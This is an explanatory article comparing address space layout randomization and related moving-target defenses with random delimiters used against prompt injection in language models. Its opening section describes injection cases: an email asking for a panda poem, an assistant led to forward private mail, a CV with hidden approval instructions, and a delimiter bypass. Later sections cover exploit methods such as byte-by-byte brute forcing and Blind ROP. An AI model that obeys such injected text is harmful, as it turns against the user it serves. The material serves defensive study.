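# Randomized and rotating defenses for language models: what address randomization teaches and what learned representations change

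## What a randomized defense hides and how a language model reads its input

A randomized defense chooses some detail of a system at random so that an attacker cannot know it in advance. Operating systems have used address space layout randomization (ASLR) since 2001. ASLR loads parts of a program at random memory addresses, so an attack that depends on a particular address fails if the address is wrong. Developers of applications built on large language models have borrowed the idea. They put text from outside sources, such as emails and web pages, between random strings and tell the model to treat everything between the strings as material to work on, never as instructions. Some developers generate new strings for every request.

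Whether a randomized defense works depends on how hard the random detail is to guess and whether the attacker needs it at all. The odds of a correct guess are calculated the same way for a memory address and a string in a prompt. But how much the attacker needs the detail may be very different, because a language model does not handle its input the way a processor does.

### One sequence of tokens

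A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. Software first turns a text into a list of these numbers. The model then computes which token is likely to come next, adds one to the list, and repeats. In *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) explains that this matters for security because instructions, user input and text inside delimiters all end up in the same list of numbers.

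Conversations go through the same conversion. Chat software stores them as separate messages, each with a role and some content. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that a template joins these messages into one token sequence for the model, often with control tokens that show who is speaking. These control tokens, called role tags, are one kind of surface marker, which is any string or special token that shows where a piece of text begins, ends or comes from. The quotation marks or XML tags that a developer types around a document are also surface markers.

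Role tags are conventions that a model learns in training, and they affect its output through the same next-token prediction as the rest of the input. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One uses a bracketed abbreviation before and after each user message, while the other uses a tag that names the speaker at the start of every message. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong tags. Software also has to add the tag that opens the model's own turn, because without it the model may continue the user's message instead of answering.

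Developers also want the tags to determine whose instructions the model follows. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes roles for the system, the user, the model's reply, its private reasoning and tool output, each with a different degree of authority. Text tagged as tool output comes from outside, and the model should use it as information without obeying instructions in it. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the sources of instructions, from highest authority to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool. If a developer tells a math tutor not to give away answers and a student begs for one, the model should follow the developer's instruction.

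OpenAI trains this ranking into its models by rewarding them for obeying the higher-ranking instruction when instructions in a conversation conflict. The models learn a tendency to follow the ranking, which is weaker than the separation in older software. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A developer can use a parameterised query to send a database its command and the user's data separately, and the database engine will then never execute the data as a command, whatever characters the data contains. A language model has no such separation inside it; David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'".

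### An email with an instruction in it

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize their latest email. The assistant calls a mail tool, and the software adds the message to the token sequence, which now holds the developer's system prompt, the user's request and the email, each preceded by its own tag. In the email, a colleague moves Thursday's meeting to Friday, and the last line asks for a poem about pandas instead of a summary. A good response gives the new date and perhaps mentions the odd request. If the assistant writes the poem, the sender of the email has taken over the user's task.

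That is prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source gets a model to follow instructions that its operator or user did not give. The panda poem is harmless, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the same kind of attack on an assistant that can also send mail. The planted instruction leads it to forward the user's private emails to the attacker. A model can do damage without tools too, as in David C's example of a CV with hidden text instructing a recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate.

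The email case is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never uses the assistant and only leaves text where the assistant will retrieve it. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training forbids, and writers classify it differently. Shi and colleagues count it as a type of direct prompt injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) puts jailbreaks in a broader class, "direct prompting attacks"; direct prompt injection is the subset in which the user's instructions come after higher-trust ones, such as a system prompt. Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Under his definitions, reproduced in the maxime.sh blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking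 Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text in its prompt, while a jailbreak attacks the safety filters in the model itself.

Willison's distinction is useful for judging markers because a marker can only separate texts that come from different people. The email comes from an outsider and the request comes from the user, so a marker can separate them. In a plain jailbreak, the harmful request is the user's own message, and correctly tagging it as user text doesn't help because the model is supposed to answer users. Conversely, Shi and colleagues point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow injected instructions, because they look legitimate to it. Forwarding an email, for example, is an ordinary request to a mail assistant, and the only problem here is that it came from an outsider instead of the user.

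### What stays secret, and how much secrecy it gives

Anyone who relies on a random detail should assume that the attacker knows everything else about the system. This rule goes back to August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six principles for military ciphers in 1883. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states its modern form, which is that a cipher system's security must rest only on the choice of its keys, and designers should treat the rest, including the algorithm, as public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs also wanted keys to be easy to change. Petitcolas reads the two demands together as advice to give any security system few secrets and make them easy to replace, since every secret is a possible point of failure.

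When an assistant encloses emails in random strings, the current string is the key and the method is public. The method includes which texts the application encloses, how long the strings are, and how the system prompt describes them. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defense has to hold against an attacker who has read the application's source code and lacks only the current string.

The protection an unknown string gives depends on its entropy, which NIST's glossary entry *Entropy* defines as the uncertainty an attacker faces about the value of a secret. Entropy is measured in bits, and a secret with n bits is as uncertain as a random choice among 2^n equally likely values. Suppose the marker consists of eight random hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). Each digit has 16 possible values, which is 4 bits, so the marker has 32 bits and 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A single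 guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of success, and a million different guesses against the same marker have about a 1 in 4,300 chance. With sixteen digits, the marker has 64 bits, and a million guesses have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance.

These figures hold only if all values are equally likely. For unequal probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the general formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. With 16 equally likely markers, H is 4 bits. If a faulty generator instead picks one marker half of the time and each of the other 15 with probability 1/30, H is about 2.95 bits. That overstates the protection, because an attacker who always guesses the most common marker is right half of the time, as with a one-bit secret. For this reason, some of the standards in NIST's glossary use min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely value and is 1 bit in this example.

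An attacker can also learn a secret without guessing it, for example if the assistant repeats its marker in a reply that the attacker sees. A rotating defense limits the damage by randomly choosing a new marker on a schedule or for every request, so that a leaked one is useless by the next email. This is a form of moving target defense, which NIST's glossary describes as controlled change across several dimensions of a system to make attackers less certain, give them less time and require more effort from them. In a Kansas State University dissertation, Zhuang (2015) argued that attackers have unlimited time to study a system that stays the same, and that reconfiguring it invalidates what they have learned.

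### What the attacker knows, and how testers count success

Claims about any of these defenses mean little unless they state what the attacker could see. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, the numbers set by training. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. In a middle case, the attacker also sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. Shi and colleagues call this gray-box access, while *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a form of black-box access. Access to the model is separate from knowledge of the random draw, so an attacker with a complete copy of the model still does not know a marker that the application draws when the email arrives.

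Testers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends heavily on what they count. Shi and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the model issues a working function call that sends the user's private data to the attacker. Writing out the call in a reply does not count. They also test each injected text on conversations that were not used to design it, and report the rate for the most successful text. The average over all the texts would be lower. A low rate can also mislead because attackers may try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63 percent.

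The choice of attacks matters even more. A static attack comes from a fixed list written without regard to the defense under test. An attacker develops an adaptive attack against that particular defense, either knowing how it works or learning from its responses. Nasr and colleagues trace the case for adaptive testing to Kerckhoffs's assumption that the enemy knows the system. Such an enemy will design the attack around the defense, so a score against an old list of prompts doesn't show how well the defense will hold up. They also assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and would not accept a defense that a cluster of graphics processors could break in a day. A marker with enough entropy easily meets that last standard if the attacker can only guess.

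### Does the attack need the marker?

ASLR works because the attacks it stops need an exact address. If one digit is wrong, the processor goes to the wrong place. Instructions to a language model tolerate far more variation, because the model responds to much the same meaning when the wording, formatting, spelling or language changes. The panda request would still be a panda request in French, in capitals or with two typing errors.

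Jailbreaks provide evidence for this. NIST describes a family of them called "mismatched generalization". A model's general training covers a much wider range of text than its safety training, so it understands some inputs that it has not learned to refuse. Attackers have found such inputs in ciphers, symbol substitutions, Pig Latin, unusual synonyms and less common languages. David C concludes that attackers have endless ways to rephrase a prompt to get past a filter that blocks known phrases.

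Different wordings of the same argument are not interchangeable to a model. Ye and colleagues found that rewriting a text in another style, with its argument intact, can greatly change whether a model goes along with it. An attacker needs only one version that works, and can search for it.

Willison showed in May 2023 that an unwanted instruction could get past delimiters without imitating them. An online course presented in partnership with OpenAI had recommended delimiters to protect a summarizing application from unwanted instructions, such as a request for a poem about pandas. An attacker could put the delimiter into the untrusted text so that the enclosed part seemed to end early. Willison granted that an application could prevent this by removing delimiters from the input or choosing random ones each time. But he then got the poem with an input that contained no delimiters. It contained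 text suggesting that the summary was already finished, followed by a new request. This one handmade example on a 2023 chat model proves that such attacks were possible, but it doesn't show how often they succeed, particularly against newer models trained to prioritize some instructions over others.

Randomization helps when an attack must contain the hidden detail. If an attack on a language model must contain the marker, a developer can make success as unlikely as they like by adding digits. Otherwise, the added digits protect only against forged markers. Suppose that 1 percent of injected instructions succeed while placed between two intact 32-bit markers. The attacker's chance per attempt is then 1 in 100, the same as for guessing a secret of about 6.6 bits, and lengthening the markers to 64 or 128 bits would not reduce it.

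## Address randomization and its measured entropy, from 2001

An attack on a program's memory needs an address that ASLR hides. The best-known kind of memory-corruption attack is the buffer overflow. When a program calls a function, it stores a return address, the location where the processor will continue once the function has finished. If the program then copies an overlong input into a buffer without checking the length, the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which can include the return address. The processor will jump to whatever address it finds there, so the attacker gains control only if that address holds something useful. A wrong address usually crashes the program.

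Early attackers put their own machine code in the input and pointed the return address at it. Some operating systems then stopped allowing any region of memory to be both writable and executable, so that injected code could not run. Attackers turned to code already in memory, above all libc, the standard C library, which every Unix program loads. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, by Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), explains that this technique, called return-to-libc, depends on knowing where the library's functions are. Without randomization, libc's address is predictable, so an attacker can write it into the attack in advance and use the same attack on every machine that runs the same software.

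### How PaX hid the addresses

The developers of PaX, a set of security patches for the Linux kernel, produced the first implementation of ASLR in 2001, according to *Exploiting Linux and PaX ASLR's Weaknesses on 32-bit and 64-bit Systems* (Marco Gisbert and Ripoll, 2016). The developers, posting as PaXTeam, wrote in *Increasing the range of address-space layout randomization* (2015) that the design had not changed since.

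PaX divides a program's memory into three areas. The executable area holds the program's own code and data, the mapped area holds libraries such as libc, and the stack holds return addresses and functions' working data. When a program starts, the kernel picks one random offset for each area and moves the whole area by that amount. On 32-bit x86 processors, the offset has 16 bits of randomness for the executable area, 16 for the mapped area and 24 for the stack.

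PaX randomizes only 16 bits of a library's 32-bit address. The kernel hands out memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, so the lowest 12 bits cannot vary. PaX also leaves the top 4 bits fixed, because changing them would make it hard to find room for large blocks of memory.

Because the three offsets are independent, an attack that needs addresses from two areas has to get both right. Traditional return-to-libc attacks needed both a stack address and a libc address, a total of 40 bits if the attacker must guess them at once. PaX's design document warns that an attacker may not have to guess every bit the kernel randomizes. If the attacker can fill a large stretch of memory with copies of the same data, any guess that lands among the copies works, and each doubling of the stretch can save the attacker up to one bit.

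### Apache in 216 seconds

Shacham and colleagues found a way to attack PaX without guessing any stack address, so an attacker had to guess only the 16-bit offset of the mapped area. Trying all 65,536 possible offsets in order takes at most 65,536 tries and about 32,768 on average.

They tested this on the Apache web server. The current version had no known buffer overflow, so they added one modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle module for Apache. The experiment therefore measures how well ASLR protects a program that already has a usable bug, which is its purpose. Over ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, and on average it took 216 seconds and only about 6.4 megabytes of network traffic.

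Apache's way of handling connections made the search easier. A parent process creates child processes to answer requests, and on Unix each of these children is a copy of its parent, with the same memory layout. A wrong guess crashed one child, and the parent replaced it with another copy, so the attacker could rule out that offset and try the next. A correct guess revealed the layout of all the children.

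PaX's developers anticipated that attackers would guess addresses, and recommended pairing ASLR with software that detects and reacts to crashes, which PaX itself does not include. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this could work. If the monitor shuts the server down after a crash, anyone who can cause a crash can take the site offline. If it alerts an administrator, the attack may well be over before that person reads the alert. A monitor that reacts to ten crashes a minute still permits nine guesses a minute, and blocking the source fails when the guesses come from thousands of hijacked computers.

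These objections are strongest when entropy is low. At nine guesses a minute, an average search would take about two and a half days with 16 bits of entropy and around 28 years with 28 bits.

### Why rotation adds at most one bit

Giving each new child process its own layout would improve the defense, because the attacker would learn nothing from a failed guess. Shacham and colleagues calculated how much this helps. Let N be the number of equally likely values.

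If the secret stays fixed, the attacker never repeats a guess. The correct value is equally likely to be anywhere in the attacker's list, so the probability of succeeding on exactly the t-th try is 1/N for every t from 1 to N. The expected number of tries is

(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2,

or about N/2.

If the defender redraws the secret after every guess, each try succeeds with probability 1/N, whatever came before. Let E be the expected number of tries. The attacker always makes one, and with probability 1 − 1/N is then back at the start, so

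E = 1 + (1 − 1/N) E, which gives E = N.

Rotation thus multiplies the expected work by 2N/(N + 1), which is always less than 2. For the PaX offset, the average rises from 32,768 tries to 65,536. Since one extra bit of entropy doubles N, rotation adds at most as much work as one extra bit would. Redrawing more than once between guesses adds no further work for the attacker.

For an attacker who gets only a few tries, rotation makes even less difference. PaX's document gives the probability of success within x tries as x/N for a fixed layout and 1 − (1 − 1/N)^x for one that changes each time. With 16 bits and 1,000 tries, the probabilities are 1.53 percent and 1.51 percent. The difference becomes large only as the number of tries approaches N. After N tries, the attacker is certain to have found a fixed layout but has only about a 63 percent chance of having found a rotating one.

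This derivation also applies to a random string around an email in a language model's prompt, as long as the attacker has to guess the string. Redrawing a 32-bit string for every request makes guessing at most as hard as it would be with a fixed 33-bit string. Adding a ninth hexadecimal digit to a fixed string of eight would make guessing harder than that, because each digit adds four bits. The better reason to rotate, as Shacham and colleagues also note, is to limit the damage from leaks.

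### From tries to days

The Apache result also gives a rough speed. An average of 32,768 tries in 216 seconds is about 152 tries a second. At that speed:

| Random bits | Fixed layout, average time | Redrawn after each try |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 216 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 58 minutes | just under 2 hours |
| 28 | 10 days | 20 days |
| 40 | 115 years | 230 years |

The speed is approximate because it assumes that the ten trials needed the expected number of tries. The slowest run must have been slower than this estimate, since even 65,536 tries in 810 seconds is only 81 a second. But each extra bit of entropy doubles the time, so an error of a factor of two in the speed changes the estimated time by no more than one bit would.

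Shacham and colleagues saw little hope for 32-bit machines, where they thought at most 20 bits of an address could be randomized. They recommended moving to 64-bit processors, which they thought unlikely to offer fewer than 40 random bits, making their attack infeasible. They wrote that even 28 bits would be enough to stop it. At 28 bits, the attack would take about ten days of continuous crashes, which is a long time to go unnoticed on a well-run server, though perhaps not on a neglected one.

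### What operating systems provide now

Twenty years later, most desktop machines are 64-bit, but none of the major systems comes near 40 bits of entropy. In *The Illusion of Randomness*, Binosi and colleagues (2024) measured Ubuntu 22.04 with two versions of the Linux kernel, Windows 11, and macOS Ventura on Apple's M1 processor. Their test program allocated memory in many sizes and recorded around 60 addresses per run. They collected more than four million samples for each Linux kernel, and restarted the Mac about 5,500 times because macOS moves its libraries only at startup. Even millions of samples cover only a fraction of the possible addresses, so they used a statistical estimator designed for sparse data.

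| System | Program code | Libraries | Main stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaX design, 32-bit x86 | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| Linux 5.17.15 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| Linux 6.4.9 | 28.8 | 28.9 (small), 19.0 (large) | 30.8 |
| Windows 11 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 28.2 |
| macOS 13.4.1 on M1 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 12.0 |

*Entropy in bits. The PaX row gives the design values; the others are measurements by Binosi and colleagues.*

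On an ordinary 64-bit Intel-type processor, programs can use 47 bits of address, and 12 of those give the position within a page, which leaves at most 35 bits to randomize. The M1 has larger pages, which leave 33, so none of these systems could have reached 40 bits. Linux comes closest to its limit. Windows has high entropy for much of its data but not for program code and libraries, which attackers usually target. On macOS, program code has less entropy than PaX gave it on 32-bit machines in 2001.

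Binosi and colleagues assume that an attacker makes 300 guesses a second. At that rate, finding the address of program code takes about 18 days on average on Linux and about ten seconds on macOS. They use 20 bits of entropy to separate good results from bad, though they admit that this line is artificial. They recommend at least 24 bits for code and libraries. An attacker also needs a bug and a program that restarts after every crash, so these times don't predict how long an attack on a typical Mac would take.

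Some addresses are also more likely than others, so their entropy overstates the protection. Windows places many data blocks according to a triangular distribution, probably because it adds two random numbers.

The researchers tested their estimates by attacking an old version of sudo on the newer kernel. Sudo is a Linux program that runs commands with administrator rights, and this version had a bug published in 2021. The attack worked by guessing libc's address. Over 500 runs, it took an average of 555,765 tries and just under 33 minutes. Linux gives a program a new layout each time it starts, so this is the rotating case, for which the formula gives 2^19, or 524,288, tries. An attack on a fixed layout would have needed about half as many. With eight copies of the attack running at once, the first success came after about four minutes.

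They also describe an example of the weakness that PaX's document had foreseen. They measured about 22.5 bits of entropy in the address of Linux's environment variables, a block of settings passed to each program. An attacker who fills the block with copies of the same text has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting a copy on each try, equivalent to 12 bits of entropy. At 300 tries a second, 4,096 tries take about 14 seconds.

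### How large libraries lost nine bits

The 19.0 in the Linux row is a side effect of a change meant to make programs faster. In January 2024 the blogger zolutal, in *ASLRn’t*, traced it to huge pages, 2-megabyte blocks of memory that the kernel can manage as one unit. A huge page must start at a multiple of 2 megabytes, so the lowest 21 bits of its address are zero, compared with 12 for an ordinary page. Linux 5.18 began aligning every file mapping of 2 megabytes or more in this way on several widely used file systems. On some distributions libc had recently grown past that size, so its address dropped from 28 random bits to 19.

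The result was much worse for 32-bit programs. Linux gave them only 8 random bits by default, so losing 9 left none, and libc loaded at the same address every time. Ubuntu's tests had caught the problem, which had been on the public bug tracker for more than a year, but few people seem to have noticed.

Kernel developers partly fixed this by switching off the alignment on 32-bit systems. In *ASLRn't is still alive and well on x86 kernels, despite CVE-2024-26621 patch*, Dormann (2024) reported tests of several machines that July. The fix worked for 32-bit programs on a 64-bit kernel, but a large libc still had a fixed address on a fully 32-bit x86 kernel. The Debian developer Yves-Alexis Perez confirmed the fixed address on a virtual machine. Dormann investigated because the security company Qualys had just exploited a flaw in OpenSSH, the standard remote-login software. The missing randomness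 let Qualys do so in what he called a reasonable time. He thought that about 20 bits might arguably be "fine" for 64-bit systems.

Several Linux distributions made up for the loss by drawing more random bits. The old defaults of 28 and 8 bits were a compromise because more randomness scatters a program's memory and makes large free blocks harder to find, as the kernel developer Daniel Cashman explained when he made the defaults adjustable. *Autopkgtest failures on amd64*, a bug report on Ubuntu's tracker, Launchpad, records an increase from 28 to 32 bits for 64-bit programs and from 8 to 16 for 32-bit ones. Arch Linux also moved to the maximum, in a patch by Steffens (2024), in *arch/Kconfig*. The increase broke the debugging tool ThreadSanitizer until a user set the value back to 28, according to another Launchpad report, *ThreadSanitizer*.

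The main Linux kernel did not follow. Linus Torvalds removed a newly added option to use the maximum, calling it a "wrongheaded workaround" and objecting that people building a kernel could not be expected to understand the question. He conceded that 64-bit kernels might take better account of randomization when aligning large mappings. A patch posted to the Linux kernel mailing list (2026) in March describes the alignment routine as still in use for the file systems ext4, xfs and btrfs. With Ubuntu's 32 bits of randomization, a large library should therefore keep about 23 bits, which gives it sixteen times as many possible positions as in Binosi and colleagues' test.

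Administrators are unlikely to see any of this in the usual setting, randomize_va_space, which controls which areas of memory move. A separate setting controls how many random bits the kernel draws. Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)* lists three values for randomize_va_space: 0 turns ASLR off, 1 randomizes the stack and libraries, and 2, the usual default, adds the heap, the area for data that a program requests as it runs. A security checklist for Ubuntu 24.04, STIG Viewer's *Canonical Ubuntu 24.04 LTS Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025), requires a value of 2. Binosi and colleagues' machine was also set to 2, and its libc still had 19 bits of entropy.

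### What ASLR still achieves

In 2004 Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines ASLR's only benefit was to slow the spread of worms a little. That was fair for a server that kept restarting with the same layout, but ASLR helps more when the attacker cannot keep trying. If a program stays down after a crash, the attacker may get only one attempt. An attack that could succeed every time without ASLR then has a 1 in 65,536 chance with 16 bits of entropy, and about a 1 in 500,000 chance with the 19 bits of a large Linux library.

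ASLR also makes buffer overflows harder to exploit even if no one has found them yet, though it does not repair them. Failed attempts leave crashes that an administrator can investigate. ASLR uses few enough resources that developers are still adding it to systems that lack it. Wollman and Hastings (2026), in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, added it to OSv, a minimal operating system that runs a single application, by randomizing the locations of the program and its thread stacks. Before that, copies of an OSv application had nearly identical memory layouts.

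These odds apply only to an attacker who has to guess. If another bug reveals a single address in libc, the attacker can calculate every other address in the library from it, however many bits the kernel randomized.

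## Leaks, partial guesses and the limits of moving targets, 2005 to 2017

The odds calculated so far apply only if the attacker has to guess the whole secret at once and learns from a wrong guess only that it was wrong. Between 2005 and 2017, researchers got around these conditions and defeated several randomized defenses that had plenty of entropy. Some confirmed the secret one piece at a time, while others read it out of the running program or inferred it from timing. Some older attacks never needed the secret.

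### Guessing one byte at a time

Suppose a program protects itself with a random 64-bit value, which is eight bytes long. An attacker who must guess all eight bytes together faces 2^64 possible values, or about 18 billion billion. Now suppose the attacker can test the first byte alone. A byte has 256 possible values, so 256 tries are enough to find it. The attacker keeps that byte fixed, searches for the second, and continues to the eighth. The whole search takes at most

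8 × 256 = 2,048 tries,

and about 1,028 on average. At the speed of the Apache attack, roughly 152 tries a second, 2,048 tries take 13 seconds. Trying all 2^64 values would take almost four billion years.

A secret made of b pieces with s values each has s^b possible values, but an attacker who can test each piece separately needs at most b × s tries to find it. Making the secret longer therefore adds little protection. A ninth byte added to an eight-byte secret multiplies the number of possible values by 256 but adds at most 256 tries to the search. The difficulty of the search depends mainly on the size of the smallest piece that the attacker can test separately.

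The search works only if the attacker can tell a correct partial guess from a wrong one and the secret doesn't change between guesses. Servers that replace each crashed process with an identical copy, as Apache did, keep the secret the same.

*Where's the FEEB?* (Sovarel, Evans and Paul, 2005) used this kind of search against instruction-set randomization, a defense that two groups had proposed in 2003. The defense scrambles a program's machine code with a random key and unscrambles each instruction just before the processor executes it. If an attacker injects code without knowing the key, unscrambling turns that code into gibberish, which usually crashes the program. One proposal repeated a 32-bit key, and the other, RISE, used a key as long as the program.

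Guessing a 32-bit key all at once could take up to 4.3 billion tries. Sovarel and colleagues calculated that their faster method needs about 1,024 at most, or 256 for each of the four bytes, though it requires a kind of bug that they thought was rare. A slower method works with more bugs but has to find the first two bytes together, which raises the maximum to 66,048. In tests on longer keys, the slower method took an average of 8,636 tries and just over six minutes to recover 100 bytes, which they estimated is enough to run injected code of any length. Those 100 bytes contain 800 random bits, but recovering them took about as many tries as guessing a 14-bit secret all at once.

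The test conditions favored the attacker. Sovarel and colleagues wrote the vulnerable server themselves and switched off ASLR. They also had to modify RISE, because the original version gave each new server process its own key for the memory where the injected code would go, which was enough to stop the attack. The experiment is evidence against designs that keep a key after a crash. Choosing a new key after every crash would fix those designs, but anyone able to crash the server could then keep it busy restarting. A modern cipher such as AES would also prevent the search, but decrypting every instruction with it might be too slow.

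By 2014, attackers were already using the byte-by-byte search to find stack canaries, random values that a program places in front of its return addresses and checks before using those addresses. That year, *Hacking Blind*, by Bittau, Belay and colleagues, extended the search to the return addresses themselves, which ASLR randomizes. On 64-bit Linux, where an address had 28 random bits, the search took 640 tries on average, compared with about 134 million for guessing the whole address at once.

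Their full attack, Blind ROP, works on a program the attacker has never seen. Return-oriented programming (ROP) strings together fragments of a program's own code, which attackers normally find by studying a copy of the program. Blind ROP finds them remotely by sending requests, each of which reveals only whether the server crashed. The researchers took over the nginx web server with 2,401 requests in one minute, and the MySQL database with 3,851 requests in 20 minutes.

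Blind ROP fails if a server randomizes all of its code and draws a new layout after each crash. Bittau and colleagues recommend both measures. MySQL did draw a new layout, but in its default configuration the program's own code stayed at a fixed address, and the particular bug let the researchers avoid the canary. They are less sure about making a server wait after a crash. With a 30-second wait, a version of the attack tailored to nginx would take about eight hours and might go unnoticed overnight on a small site.

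### Reading the secret instead

Attackers could calculate a whole library's layout from one leaked address, so several groups proposed fine-grained randomization, which also shuffles the functions or even the individual instructions inside the library. A single leaked address then reveals little about where the library's other code is.

In 2013, Snow, Monrose and colleagues showed in *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* that an attacker can get around this by leaking more than one address. They assumed that the attacker knew one address of some code and had a bug that allowed repeated reads of memory. Their software read the program's code as it stood in memory and built the attack on the spot, so it didn't matter how the defense had shuffled the code. They also found slightly more usable code fragments in libraries altered by a randomizing tool than in the originals.

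The attack took 22.5 seconds on Internet Explorer 8, using a real bug. The researchers had no public bug for Internet Explorer 10, so they installed a faulty plugin of their own. The attack took 15.4 seconds there with an awkward leak and 2.3 seconds with a convenient one.

Rotation could stop this attack if the layout changed before the attack finished, but frequent changes slow the machine. Snow and colleagues cite a system for operating system kernels that slowed the machine by nearly 50 percent when it changed the layout every second, and by over 10 percent when it did so every five seconds. Even if a browser changed its layout every five seconds, a 2.3-second attack starting at a random moment would finish before the next change a little more than half the time.

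All of these attacks need a software bug that leaks information or a server that tolerates crashes, but the attack in *ASLR on the Line* (Gras, Razavi and colleagues, 2017) needs neither. Whenever a program uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in a set of tables and keeps recently used parts of these tables in a fast memory called a cache. The address determines which parts of the cache the processor fills. A script on a web page can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache have changed, and then infer the address.

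Their attack, AnC, removed 28 bits of entropy in 150 seconds without a crash. In ten trials on Firefox, it always found all but one of the random bits. On Chrome, it found 33 of 35 bits in eight of ten trials. It worked on all 11 processors they tried, including Intel, AMD and ARM designs.

Chrome's extra randomization made the AnC attack easier. The browser picks a new random location for every large block of data to hinder attackers who rely on memory being reused predictably. But AnC works best when a block is in a favorable position, and each new location gives the attacker another chance to get one.

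According to The Register's *ASLR-security-busting JavaScript hack demo'd by university boffins* (2017), Apple changed its browser engine in response, but a complete fix might require new processors. Gras and colleagues recommended giving up ASLR as a defense altogether, which seems too strong. AnC requires an attacker who can run code on the victim's machine, which every web page can do in a browser but a stranger sending requests to a server normally cannot. AnC also only finds addresses, so the attacker still needs a bug to use them.

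### When changing the secret helps

In 2011, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, worked out which attacks a defender can stop by changing the secret. In their model, the defender runs a version of a service that depends on a random key of N bits. Any given attack works for some of the possible keys. If it works for W of them, and all keys are equally likely, a single try succeeds with probability

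W / 2^N.

An attack that needs the exact key has W = 1. If an attacker makes the same attack work for 128 different keys, W is 2^7, and a 28-bit key protects no better than a 21-bit one. If the attack doesn't depend on the key at all, W equals 2^N and the probability is 1, whatever N is.

Evans and colleagues sort attacks into five classes:

| Class | What the attacker does | Benefit of changing the key |
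|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses nothing that depends on the key | None |
| Deputy | Gets the program to apply the key to the attacker's input | None |
| Brute force and entropy reduction | Guesses the key, or makes one guess work for many keys | At most doubles the work |
| Probing | Learns the key first, then attacks | Some, if changes are very frequent |
| Incremental | Learns the key in several pieces | Potentially large |

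Changing the key does not stop a deputy attack, because the program always has the current key. To stop a probing attack, the defender has to change the key between the leak and the attack. An attacker's software can build the attack automatically, so the defender has about the time of two network round trips to do this.

Changing the key helps most against attacks that find it piece by piece. The limit of one extra bit from rotation applies only when the attacker has to guess the whole key at once. In a byte-by-byte search, each change makes every byte found so far useless.

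Evans and colleagues use a four-byte key as their example. With a fixed key, the attacker needs at most 1,024 tries. If the defender changes the key every m tries, the attacker has to find all four bytes within m tries. Let x₁ be the number of tries that the first byte takes, and so on. Each x is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 256, and the attacker succeeds if x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ is at most m. For the values of m below, the number of combinations that satisfy this is m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3)/24, out of 256^4. Dividing m by the resulting probability gives the approximate average number of tries:

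| Key changes every | Average tries | Time at 152 tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 514 | 3 seconds |
| 100 tries | 110,000 | 12 minutes |
| 50 tries | 930,000 | 1.7 hours |
| 25 tries | 8.5 million | 15.5 hours |
| 4 tries | 17 billion | 3.6 years |

Evans and colleagues considered changing the key every 50 or 100 tries ineffective. If it changes every four tries, the attacker would do better to guess the whole key each time, which would take 4.3 billion tries on average. Rotation cannot raise that number further. They report that a system for instruction-set randomization could change its key every 100 milliseconds, or about once every 15 tries at the Apache speed, with an average slowdown of 14 percent. The defender can also change the key after each crash, though a clever attacker may find a way to test guesses without causing one.

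Combining two defenses can also help if the attacker cannot test them separately. With 24 bits of address randomization on top of scrambled instructions, a guess at one byte of the instruction key fails unless the address is also right. The attacker must then guess at least 32 bits at once instead of 8.

Evans and colleagues also describe a design that keeps nothing secret. The defender runs two copies of a server with no memory address in common, sends every input to both, and treats any difference in behavior as a sign of attack. Even an attacker who knows both layouts cannot write an address that works in both copies. But the system must handle every request twice, and two copies of a program with several threads may behave differently even without an attack.

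### Attacks that never use the secret

An attacker can also circumvent a randomized defense without guessing or leaking its secret. The oldest example is return-to-libc, which defeats instruction-set randomization because the attacker reuses library code instead of injecting new code. The library's instructions are already scrambled with the right key, so the processor unscrambles them as usual. ASLR does hinder this attack, though.

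ASLR in Mac OS X Snow Leopard randomized the positions of libraries but left the stack, the heap and the program's code at fixed addresses, which an attacker could use. Even where ASLR moves everything, the distances within each block usually stay the same. Suppose a program keeps a user's name next to a field that says whether the user is an administrator. An overlong name can overwrite that field wherever the record is in memory, because the attacker needs to know only the distance between the two fields, which is the same on every machine.

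Defenders can close some of these gaps by also randomizing the location of the program's code or the order of fields in a record, although Evans and colleagues warn that reordering fields safely requires a deeper analysis of the program.

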